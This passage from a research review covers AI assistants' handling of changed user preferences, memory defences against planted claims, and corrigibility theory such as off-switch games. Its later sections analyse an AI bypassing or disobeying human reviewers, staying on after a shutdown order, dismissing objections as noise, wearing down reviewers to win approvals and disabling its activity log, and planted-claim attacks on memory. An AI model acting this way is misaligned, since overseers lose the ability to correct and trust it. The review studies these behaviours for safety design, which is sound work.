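Li and colleagues kept only hard questions. To remove those that a model could answer from the wording alone, they gave each candidate question to five models without the user's full history and discarded it if any of the five answered correctly. Only 9.4% of the 45,006 candidates remained. If the models had guessed at random, about 33% would have remained (0.8⁵), so the wording must often have given the answer away.

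In the remaining questions, the correct reply tends to look less suitable than some other reply to anyone who hasn't read the history, so a model that picks whatever sounds most helpful can score below 20%. Opus 4.5 scored 73.7% when the researchers also kept questions that only three or four of the five models got wrong. Its 52.8% therefore doesn't estimate how often an assistant would serve a user correctly in everyday use.

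A filter like this also lets faulty questions through, because models will usually get a question wrong if its official answer is wrong. As a check, three people reviewed 60 of the questions. For each one, they read what the user had said about the life event and saw the old preference and five possible new ones. At least two of the three picked the official answer in 86.7% of cases. This suggests that most questions are sound, although the people had a much easier task than the models because they read one short conversation and knew which preference to think about.

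### The effect of one added sentence

The researchers gave two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a sample of 200 questions about changed preferences. Each model answered every question three times, with different amounts of evidence. The table shows how often each model chose the correct reply and how often it chose the reply that fitted the old preference.

| Evidence | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: outdated | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: outdated |
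|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Cutting the history from about 117,000 tokens to 5,300 helped neither model, so the length of the history was not the main problem. Adding one sentence that stated the new preference raised the two models' accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points. When the models were given only the relevant conversations, more than half of each model's wrong answers reflected the outdated preference, so their tendency to choose the old preference is much clearer here than in the main test.

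Gemini's gain is less certain than it looks. When Li and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox, Gemini's accuracy rose by 4.6 points, compared with 6.7 for a paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it. For GPT-6 Astra, the irrelevant sentence made almost no difference, while the paraphrase added 17 points.

GPT-6 Astra still got half of the 200 questions wrong after the user had stated the change. Unclear replies may explain some of these errors, since GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each named the intended preference only about 82% of the time when shown a single reply. But Gemini 4 Argon got 69% of the same questions right.

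Many assistants search old conversations or keep notes on them instead of rereading them, and both approaches made the results worse. With a standard keyword search, Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% to 42%. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with the 22.1% expected from picking conversation turns at random. Keyword search depends on shared words, and a message about a restaurant fire has few in common with a request for encouragement. GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 42.0% when they answered from their own notes on the relevant conversations, even though their instructions were to record any changed preference.

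Neither of these two models took the full test. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which are among the strongest public models in December 2026, did not take any of it. They may do considerably better than the 25 models in the main test, since Gemini 4 Argon answered 63.5% of its sample correctly, while Opus 4.5 answered 51.3% of all the questions about changed preferences correctly.

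It is also debatable whether an assistant should make these inferences at all. A language model invented each life event together with the preferences it changed. People can often guess the intended change, but that doesn't mean a fire would make real restaurant owners stop liking stories. In the researchers' survey, large shifts in several preferences followed only a minority of planned events, even before allowing for noise. An assistant that assumed a new preference after every big event would make many false updates. In practice it could ask the user, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow that.

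### Knowing when to ask, but not asking

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das et al., 2026) studies this choice between acting and asking. The paper calls a preference "established" if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, "uncertain" if the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, and "revised" if it has changed but the user has not yet stated the new one. For example, a simulated university employee always books three-star hotels. She then says she "might push the boat out a bit" for a reunion weekend, which makes the preference uncertain. Later her preference changes to four stars, and the old preference counts as revised until she states the new one.

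The researchers showed people 500 conversations and asked which reply they preferred, with three people judging each conversation. The replies used five strategies.

| Strategy | What the assistant does | Chosen when established | Chosen when uncertain | Chosen when revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Acts on the known preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Elicit | Asks an open question | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
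| Confirm | Asks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Hedge | Offers several options | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Recalibrate | Acknowledges the change and drops the old preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

When a preference could no longer be relied on, people didn't much mind which cautious strategy the assistant used, as long as it didn't simply act on the old preference. But they were judging somebody else's conversation, so they didn't have to answer the assistant's questions. Users who have to answer those questions may like them less.

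Dey and colleagues then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 25,006 turns of simulated conversation in five languages. In one test, the models chose among four replies, two of which used an acceptable strategy. In the other, they wrote their own replies, and a panel of language models classified each reply's main strategy.

| State of the preference | Chose an acceptable reply | Wrote an acceptable reply |
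|---|---|---|
| Established | 90% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 82% | 37% |
| Revised | 84% | 48% |

The format of the first test accounts for part of the gap, because a model that guessed would be right half the time. If the models knew the answer in some cases and guessed in the rest, a score of 82% would mean they knew it in about 65% of cases, which is still far more than 37%. The scoring of written replies also matters, since many replies follow the old preference and end with a question. When the researchers accepted any reply that contained an acceptable strategy, the score under uncertainty rose from 37% to 49%.

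The models could write the cautious replies, since they used a given strategy 95% of the time when the researchers told them to. Without that instruction, 59% of their replies mainly acted on the old preference when it was uncertain, and 52% did when it was revised. The reviewer's agent might therefore pick "Do you still want me to propose deletions?" from a list of good replies but keep proposing deletions in its own messages.

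Changing the prompts didn't solve the problem. Giving the models the correct state of each preference had almost no effect. Worked examples raised the share of acceptable replies by 4.7 points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for established ones, because the models became more hesitant in general.

Training helped more. In four small open models, a simple classifier could identify the state of the preference from the model's internal activity about 80% of the time, but this information was almost unrelated to the strategy the model then used. The researchers therefore added a training reward for internal activity that matched the strategies people prefer in each state. The share of acceptable replies rose from 48% to 65.5%, compared with 55.5% for the same kind of training without the reward.

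Some of the errors under "revised" may be due to the test's design. A planning program sets in advance when a simulated user's preference will change, and it can schedule changes that the user gives no sign of. An assistant could then lose marks for following the old preference when it had no reason to doubt it. This probably doesn't affect most cases, since people who took the multiple-choice test picked an acceptable reply 92% of the time.

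### A student who changes preference during a lesson

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, tested a change in preference that users react to openly. Their AI tutor teaches either by explaining things or by asking questions, and a small classifier picks the style before each turn based on the conversation so far. Another language model plays the student, whose preferred style switches at a random point between the tutor's second and seventh turns. The student doesn't announce the switch but complains when the tutor carries on as before, for instance by demanding "a real question".

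The tutor changed style at the first opportunity in 39.8% of 1,000 lessons. In 338 lessons it never changed to the new style. It missed 113 of 500 switches from explanations to questions and 225 of 500 from questions to explanations.

Some of these misses were hard to avoid, because a switch at turn seven of an eight-turn lesson leaves only one turn to respond. But a tutor with a 40% chance of noticing at each remaining turn would have missed about 24% of switches, and this one missed 34%. So in some lessons it probably had little chance of noticing, however many turns remained. The classifier was trained only on students whose preferences never changed, which may have made it rely too much on the start of the conversation.

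Before the switch, students accepted 84.9% of the tutor's turns without objecting, compared with 77.4% for the same language model without the two trained styles. From the third turn after the switch, the figures were 70.7% and 70.3%, so the benefit of personalisation had almost disappeared. Failure to detect the switch explains only part of this drop, because students accepted only 74.0% of turns from a version of the tutor that was told about the switch in advance. Shen and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a stronger one might detect more switches. Real students might also be harder to interpret, since some would go quiet instead of complaining.

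### A memory that can wait or ask

An assistant that notices a possible change has to decide what to do with it. Hossain and colleagues built a system called CAPTURE to make this decision. Suppose its memory holds the belief that the reviewer accepts automatic deletions, and it then reads "no more deletions". It can do one of six things:

1. Keep the old belief, for example because the remark was sarcastic.
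2. Add a new belief alongside it.
3. Narrow the old belief, if the reviewer objects only to deleting customer data.
4. Revise the old belief.
5. Quarantine the new claim until there is more evidence for it.
6. Ask the reviewer.

A quarantined claim stays in memory but can't affect any reply. If nothing supports it within 14 days, the system drops it.

CAPTURE also sorts beliefs by how long they are likely to last. Stable values change over months, contextual preferences belong to a project or topic, and temporary goals belong to one session. Confidence in each kind fades at a different rate. Before a learned adjustment is applied, nine days without new support reduce confidence to 91% of its starting level for a stable value, 41% for a contextual preference and 1% for a temporary goal. A goal from one session therefore has little influence a week later.

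The system overwrites a stable value only after the user has expressed the new view twice in separate sessions or three times in one session, and it must be at least 80% confident each time. This stops one planted sentence from replacing a stable value, but it also delays real changes. If the agent had stored the reviewer's acceptance of deletions as a stable value, one clear "no more deletions" would not be enough to replace it.

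CAPTURE asks a question when it is sufficiently unsure which action to take. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities it gives to the six actions, which is 0 if one action is certain and 1.79 if all six are equally likely. Hossain and colleagues set the threshold at 1.24 so that the system would ask in at most one turn out of twelve. But if the system gives a 50% probability to keeping the old belief and 50% to revising it, the entropy is only 0.69, so it picks one without asking. A question would be especially useful then, because the two actions have opposite effects.

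### Why the two error rates can't both be low

The limit on simple rules mentioned earlier follows from a short argument. Suppose a rule accepts a share *g* of genuine revisions and a share *p* of planted claims. It makes a missed update when it rejects a genuine revision and a false update when it accepts a planted claim, so its two error rates add up to

**(1 − g) + p = 1 − (g − p)**

To make this sum small, the rule has to accept genuine revisions much more often than planted claims, which is possible only if the two differ in the features the rule uses. The total variation distance, *δ*, is the largest value of *g* − *p* that any rule using those features could achieve, so the two error rates add up to at least 1 − *δ*.

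The rules look only at a claim's timing and source. For the worst case, Hossain and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the conversation and knows how the system works. The attacker can choose a planted claim's wording, its timing and some of its channels, but can't log in as the user or falsify the user's answer to a question. The researchers also assume that attacks don't affect what genuine revisions look like. That assumption could fail if users start to word their requests differently after an attack.

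In 480 matched pairs of simulated episodes, the researchers estimated *δ* at 0.335 for their own attacks. Any rule that uses only the two features must therefore have error rates that add up to at least 66.5%. A rule that trusts only statements from the user's own channel accepted 20.8% of planted claims and rejected 45.6% of genuine revisions. These rates add up to almost exactly that minimum, so a better rule using the same two features could hardly have lowered the total.

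A separate classifier that read each conversation's whole history had a balanced accuracy of 83.5%, so its two error rates added up to 33%, about half as much. But it was tested against only one fixed method of attack, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could try to imitate a genuine history too.

### Comparison with simpler rules

Hossain and colleagues compared CAPTURE with other memory systems on 480 new simulated episodes. The table includes a system that favours recent statements, one that trusts only the user's own channel, and a standard transformer neural network trained on the same labelled examples as CAPTURE. A planted claim counts as successful if it affects a reply.

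| System | Genuine changes followed | Jokes, typos and weak hints adopted | Planted claims that succeeded | Success of an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours recent statements | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% | Not tested |
| Trusts only the user's channel | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| Transformer with the same training labels | 82.1% | 12.4% | 15.9% | 27.9% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% | 24.7% |

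The approach that favoured recent statements caught slightly more genuine changes than CAPTURE, but it adopted more than four times as many jokes, typos and planted claims. The channel-based rule was safer but missed a quarter of the genuine changes. When users unknowingly pasted planted passages into the chat, the passages succeeded 43.6% of the time against this rule and 17.5% against CAPTURE.

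Most of CAPTURE's advantage over the simple rules seems to come from its labelled training examples, since the transformer nearly matched it on every measure except planted claims. The separate timescales and the learned model of elapsed time contributed less.

When an attacker studied a copy of CAPTURE and adapted the wording of planted claims to it, the claims' success rate rose from 11.5% to 24.7%. This is slightly above the 22.1% for the rule based on channels, but the difference is within the margin of error. That rule was barely affected because it ignores wording. CAPTURE still followed more genuine changes, so neither system is clearly better if attackers are likely to adapt. Twelve outside testers who knew nothing about the system's design succeeded with 18.3% of their claims against CAPTURE and 26.3% against the rule based on channels.

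Hossain and colleagues also ran CAPTURE on HorizonBench without further training. It scored 0.78 for revising beliefs, about the same as the 0.79 scored by the system that favours recent statements, which is plausible for a test with no attackers. CAPTURE resolved contradictions better, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.58. These scores appear to measure something different from Opus 4.5's 52.8% accuracy, so they don't show that CAPTURE did better than that model. CAPTURE also couldn't ask questions in this test.

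### Real users, and who decides what is genuine

CAPTURE's evaluation is the only one of these that included conversations with real users. These are harder to score than conversations with simulated users, whose preferences are written down, so researchers can check every answer. Forty people talked to an assistant in four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After each session, they judged whether each preference the software had extracted was genuine, temporary, specific to one context or incorrect. The researchers then replayed the conversations to each memory system and added six planted claims per person.

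A judge preferred replies based on CAPTURE's memory to unpersonalised ones in 67.5% of comparisons, compared with 60.5% for the system that favours recent statements and 58.5% for the rule based on channels. With only 40 people, the confidence intervals overlap. Planted claims succeeded 12% of the time against CAPTURE, 15% against the rule based on channels and 43% against the system that favours recent statements.

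In some ways, the replay was easier for CAPTURE than real use would be. When CAPTURE asked a question, the researchers answered it from the participant's stored labels, so the answer always matched what the participant had said. A real user might misunderstand the question or click through it. Participants also labelled only the preferences that the software had found, so changes it had overlooked didn't count as errors. They gave their labels the same day, before they could know whether a preference would last.

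In the simulated episodes, Hossain and colleagues count a change as genuine if the user's intended preference has really changed and the user expresses the change or confirms it later. This definition separates the user's statements from an attacker's, but it leaves out what caused the change. If the agent frightened a reviewer with misleading warnings, and the reviewer then sincerely confirmed that they wanted no more deletions, the change would meet this definition but fail the test of genuineness proposed earlier. An assistant could therefore score perfectly on any of these benchmarks and still adopt preferences that it had induced.

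The benchmarks also don't test for a lasting change in the channel, such as the redesigned screen that made every proposal look riskier. CAPTURE's episodes include jokes and typos, which are noise, but no simulated user permanently changes how they express a preference that stays the same. Researchers could fill this gap with a fairly simple experiment in which they change the interface for half of a group of real users, give some users in each half accurate new information about the risks, and see whether an assistant can tell which users have changed their minds.

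## Which error is worse for human oversight?

An AI system often has to act before anyone knows why a person's choices have changed. If it updates when the person's goals haven't changed, it may follow an impostor or a tired principal. If it fails to update when they have, the principal may be unable to correct it. Which error is worse depends mainly on what the update would allow the system to do. A system should usually accept new limits on little evidence and new freedoms only on strong evidence, although some limits are dangerous too.

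### Objections that the agent explains away

Suppose the reviewer has turned against deletions and starts to reject them. An agent that is confident in its model of the old preference can attribute the rejections to tiredness or misclicks. Further rejections may then only raise its estimate of how often the reviewer makes mistakes.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* is an essay on whether systems that learn people's goals will accept correction. A comment published with it describes an AI convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the AI may decide that they are biased against admitting their real preference. Objecting more strongly doesn't help if the AI interprets every objection this way. The user needs a control that doesn't depend on the AI's interpretation, such as a setting that removes the AI's permission to act.

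### When an assistant holds people to their old values

Missed updates could also slow down changes in people's values, a problem called value lock-in. Google DeepMind researchers modelled this in July 2026. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, each simulated person has an AI assistant and lives in surroundings that keep changing. The person's values move towards those that suit the surroundings, but also towards the assistant's record of their past values:

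**change in values = w × (values that suit the surroundings − current values) + α × (assistant's record − current values)**

**change in record = λ × (current values − record)**

Here *w* is how fast the person adapts, *α* is how strongly the assistant influences them, and *λ* is how fast the assistant updates. (The full model adds random exploration and influence between people.) If the surroundings change at a steady speed, the person ends up (*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*) time steps behind. With the paper's default values of *α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone whose assistant has no influence. An assistant that updated five times as fast would cut the lag to 24 steps.

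Sudden changes can do more damage. After a large shock, simulated people with weakly influential assistants (*α* = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with strongly influential ones (*α* = 0.5) got stuck with values that no longer suited their surroundings. People in the model stop using an assistant when it no longer matches them, but these people kept using theirs because the assistants' values were out of date in the same way. The researchers call this a trust trap, and flattery makes it worse by hiding any mismatch.

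The delay can spread to institutions if they follow what people value. If institutions adapt to people as fast as people adapt to their surroundings, the equations imply that society changes half as fast as outside pressures when assistants have no influence, and a third as fast with the default assistants.

The researchers suggest that an assistant should weaken its influence and update faster when a person's values don't suit their surroundings. Weakening the influence alone wasn't enough in their simulation, because the assistant's outdated record later pulled people back toward their old values. This remedy requires the assistant to know which values suit the surroundings, and no real assistant knows that.

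The model shows how lock-in could happen, but not how likely it is. It assumes that assistants only pull people towards their past. It also lets the assistant see people's values directly, with no redesigned screens or impostors, so faster updating has no obvious downside. The researchers do warn that in reality faster updating might make the system swing back and forth.

### Who can redirect the system?

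Faster updating is risky when the signal is unreliable, because a brief influence on the signal can redirect the system. That influence might be a sentence planted in a file or the principal's own fatigue. An agent that learned from the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who let through most of the dangerous commands, would conclude that people didn't mind such commands.

The agent may also benefit from changes it causes. If its training rewards approvals, and it treats a rise in approvals as a genuine change in the reviewer's goals, it can raise its score by wearing down the reviewer's caution. A system that updated more slowly would have less to gain from this.

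Some false updates are hard to reverse. If an agent wrongly concludes that it may turn off its activity log and does so, it removes the record that would have exposed the mistake. A missed update can also go uncorrected if the agent dismisses the objections that would have led it to fix the error.

### How sure does the system have to be?

A system can choose between the two errors by comparing their expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that a genuine change has occurred. If the system updates, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, where *C*_false is the cost of a false update. If it keeps the old model, its expected cost is *p* × *C*_missed. Updating is therefore better when

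**p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)**

If both errors cost the same, the system should update when a genuine change is more likely than not.

Suppose the reviewer seems to want no more deletions. If the agent stops by mistake, somebody has to delete a few records by hand, a loss of 1. If it wrongly carries on, it may destroy data the reviewer wanted to keep, a loss of 50. Stopping is the better choice whenever the probability that the reviewer has changed their mind is above 1/51, or about 0.02, so the agent should stop even if it thinks a change of mind is unlikely.

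Suppose the reviewer seems willing to let the agent delete records without approval. A false update could destroy data, a harm we score at 50, while a missed one means some unnecessary prompts, which we score at 1. The agent should then update only if the probability of a genuine change is above 50/51, or about 0.98. That means odds of 50 to 1 in favour, whereas for the restriction the odds could be 50 to 1 against. If the prior odds are the same in both cases, the permission needs evidence 2,500 times as strong.

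This rule lets the agent act sensibly without knowing the cause. In an earlier example, a redesigned screen was 12 times as likely as a change of mind to explain a fall in approvals. The probability that the reviewer has changed their mind is therefore 1/13, or about 8%, which is well above 2%. The agent should stop deleting records while the developers check the screen, even though the redesign probably caused the fall.

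Developers can apply the same reasoning when they set up a change detector. They can accept more false alarms in return for faster detection when an alarm would restrict the agent, and tolerate fewer when it would give the agent more freedom. When planted claims closely resemble genuine ones, the two error rates can't both be low, but developers can still favor the less harmful error.

The losses of 1 and 50 are only illustrative, and somebody has to estimate the real ones. The probability has to be that of a genuine change, so a new permission that the agent obtained by misleading the reviewer doesn't count, even if the reviewer is sincere.

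### When restrictions do harm

A false restriction does little harm only if someone notices it soon. If it does 1 unit of harm a week and nobody reviews it for a year, the total is 52, and the threshold for adopting a restriction rises from 2% to 51%. Small restrictions also accumulate. With a 2% threshold, an agent that sees 20 hints of new limits in a year, each with a 3% chance of being genuine, would adopt all of them, and about 19 would be mistakes. Since the agent is slow to accept permissions, most of these limits would probably stay until somebody deliberately reviewed them.

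Stopping can also be harmful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the shutdown requirement to particular circumstances, because the desirable behaviour may differ between them. For example, if the agent is halfway through moving a hospital's database, an abrupt halt could leave doctors without access to patient records. If wrongly accepting the halt would cause 200 units of harm and wrongly ignoring it would cause 50, the threshold for accepting it is 0.8.

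An impostor may want the agent to stop doing something. "Stop installing security updates" sounds like a restriction, but it would help an intruder. So would "Take instructions only from this account", which gives whoever holds the account control of the agent. The agent should therefore judge an instruction by its effects rather than its wording. It should demand strong evidence before accepting any change to security, monitoring or the list of people who can correct it.

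But an agent that decides for itself which halts are harmful could find reasons to ignore a justified one. It would be safer for people to list the exceptions in advance and specify a safe way to stop in each case. For instance, a halt during the hospital's database move could automatically restore the old database.

### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) to train its Claude models and to describe how they should behave. The document sets out a similar asymmetry by telling Claude to be more cautious about instructions that unlock behaviour than about those that ask for more restraint.

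In one example, a company that uses Claude in its product has allowed it to curse. A message in the user's part of the conversation then claims to come from the company and tells Claude not to curse. Claude can obey, because it would accept that request from the user anyway. If an unverified message instead asks Claude to loosen its restrictions, Claude should normally trust it no more than it trusts the user.

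This example suggests that an agent can test a suspicious order to halt by asking whether the least trusted person who could have sent it would be entitled to give it. A user can stop work on their own task, so it doesn't matter much who sent that request. The same user couldn't normally stop a company's backups, so the agent would need to verify that order.

Askell and colleagues also want Claude to comply with a request to pause if it really comes from Anthropic, even if Claude disagrees. They argue that doing nothing is rarely harmful and that being able to pause a model is an important safety mechanism. "Rarely" allows for exceptions like the hospital database. They also warn that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and want Claude to ask for clarification when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous. They don't specify how likely a change has to be before Claude acts on it, and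 Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

Under the constitution, Claude should generally put safety first when it conflicts with other aims, but should still weigh everything together. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proposes a strict ranking, in which deferring to people and preserving their access to the off switch always outrank success at the task. A system that followed this ranking would still have to work out whose orders to defer to.

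### Why would a system let itself be switched off?

Some researchers have looked for a reason within the system's own goal for it to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

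Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that a deletion is worth +10 to the reviewer and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the reviewer always decides correctly, deferring to them is worth 9 on average, because they allow the deletion when it is good and prevent it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the other options, and that it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be good or bad.

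Real reviewers make mistakes. If this one is wrong with probability *e*, deferring is worth 9(1 − *e*) − 5*e*, which is better than acting at once as long as *e* is below 36%. But if the agent is 99% sure that the deletion is good, it does better to bypass a reviewer who is wrong more than about 5% of the time. Bypassing a reviewer is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

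They also give a general formula for cases where the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

**incentive to defer = σ² × sensitivity − |μ| × chance of being overruled**

The human's sensitivity is how much more likely they are to allow an action as its value rises. The robot has more reason to defer when it is unsure and the human's sensitivity is high. But developers can't just make the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be ineffective.

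An agent that has learned from thousands of decisions may have little uncertainty left, and so little reason to defer when the reviewer changes their mind. The game doesn't cover this because it treats the human's preference as fixed. Suppose the agent that was 99% sure also allowed for a 10% chance that the reviewer had since turned against the deletion. It would then defer to a reviewer who was wrong up to 38% of the time, instead of 5%. Allowing for changes of mind could therefore help keep an experienced system correctable.

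### Where this argument fails

The agent's uncertainty protects people only if it covers the error that has occurred. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives the example of a system with a 10% chance of a sign error. One action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability. When it is worth −50, the faulty system scores it as +54 and takes it whatever the human says. This happens 5% of the time, which lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5. Since the best possible result is worth only 2, the human can expect to lose overall.

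An off switch doesn't help if the faulty system can decide whether to obey it. But if developers hard-code the response to the switch, the human can order a safe action worth 1 and switch the system off if it disobeys, for an average value of 0.9. Carey therefore recommends relying on one small piece of verified code rather than on a correct model of everything people value. This safeguard still fails if the system can avoid situations where the switch works.

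Deference can also fail without any error, because the human and the AI know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely.

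| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the person should approve only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the AI runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, the average is 1.75. So an AI that wants the best result for the person will sometimes bypass them, even though the person is perfectly rational.

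The problem disappears if the AI can tell the person which code it has. The person can then decide correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues also prove that limited communication can sometimes make an AI defer less, so adding a short message to an approval prompt won't necessarily help.

Repeated decisions can also give an AI system a reason to stay on after being told to shut down. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that the action was bad, but expects to do more good by staying on and proposing the other one. The essay's solution is to let the human say "wait" as well as "shut down". Similarly, giving a reviewer separate buttons for "not this one" and "stop proposing these" would leave the agent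 less to guess.

### Obedience while the model may be wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order a person gives with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, the second robot can do better than the first, but only by disobeying some orders. It obeys less often as it learns more, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

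This works badly if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, robots with such gaps obeyed too little and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still did better than blindly obedient ones. If a reviewer starts to care about customers' privacy but the agent's model covers only cost and speed, the agent could take privacy objections for mistakes and disregard them.

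Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect such gaps. The robot obeys its first few orders (ten in their simulation) and checks whether it can find preferences that would make each order the best choice. If it often fails to find any, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulation, this improved the performance of robots with incomplete models and didn't worsen that of the others.

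The researchers conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now. But they assume that preferences never change, so obedience at the start wouldn't protect a reviewer who changes their mind a year later. The agent could repeat the test regularly, but it would still miss some changes. For example, a newly cautious reviewer's rejection can fit a model that already includes risk tolerance, so the test finds nothing wrong.

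### When is it worth asking?

Instead of guessing, the agent could ask the reviewer. Suppose a question costs *c*, the answer is wrong with probability *e*, and the agent always follows the answer. The expected cost of asking is

**c + e × (p × C_missed + (1 − p) × C_false)**

Asking is better if its expected cost is less than that of the best choice without asking. The table uses a question cost of 0.1, a 2% rate of wrong answers, and the earlier costs of 1 and 50.

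| Possible change | Probability that it is genuine | Best choice without asking | Expected cost without asking | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New restriction | 10% | Accept it | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| New restriction | 70% | Accept it | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| New permission | 30% | Keep the old limit | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| New permission | 90% | Keep the old limit | 0.90 | 0.22 |

If the reviewer has probably imposed a new restriction, the agent should accept it without asking, because a mistaken answer could lead it to resume deleting records. Asking about a possible restriction is worthwhile when its probability is between about 0.2% and 44%. Asking about a possible new permission is worthwhile between 56% and 99.8%, so one good question can save the agent from waiting until it is 98% sure. If the answer might take a while, the agent should follow the stricter rule in the meantime, unless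 that rule is itself dangerous.

### Tired answers and leading questions

A tired reviewer may approve permissions they don't want to give. Suppose they approve 30% of these, along with every permission they do want to give. If the probability of a genuine change is 90%, asking has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 50 = 1.6. Keeping the old limit without asking is better, with an expected loss of only 0.9. Asking would be better only if the reviewer approved less than 16% of the permissions they didn't want to give.

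Too many questions can cause this fatigue. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a household robot that checks with its owner before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. The robot would rarely do anything unwanted, but it would be so annoying that it was practically useless. An agent should probably save its questions for new permissions with serious consequences, and ask them when the reviewer isn't in the middle of a long series of approvals.

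The wording of a question can also influence the answer. "Shall I keep saving you time by clearing out old records?" encourages a yes, while "Should I delete these records or leave them?" is more neutral. An agent rewarded for approvals during training may learn to ask the first kind of question. Developers could prevent this by writing the permission questions themselves and varying the order of the options.

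Asking the reviewer doesn't help if an impostor answers, so for an important permission, the agent should send the question through a separate channel that requires the reviewer to log in.

### Updates that are easy to undo

Developers can also make mistakes less harmful. Suppose the agent moves records to a recycle bin for 30 days instead of deleting them immediately. If this reduces the harm from a false permission from 50 to 5, the threshold falls from 98% to 83%. The agent can then accept a probable change of mind sooner, and the reviewer has a month to notice a mistake.

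A restriction can be provisional too. The agent could stop deleting records immediately and ask two weeks later whether the new rule should stay. This limits the harm from a false update and keeps old restrictions from accumulating. The restriction should stay until the reviewer answers, because otherwise a reviewer on holiday would lose a limit they wanted.

The reviewer can correct these mistakes only if they know about them. A notice such as "I've stopped proposing deletions because you rejected five last week", with a button to undo the change, would help the reviewer catch false updates. The agent could also list the objections it has treated as noise, so that the reviewer can catch missed updates. The notices and the list should be short, since people will stop reading long ones, and the agent should send them somewhere an impostor can't delete them.
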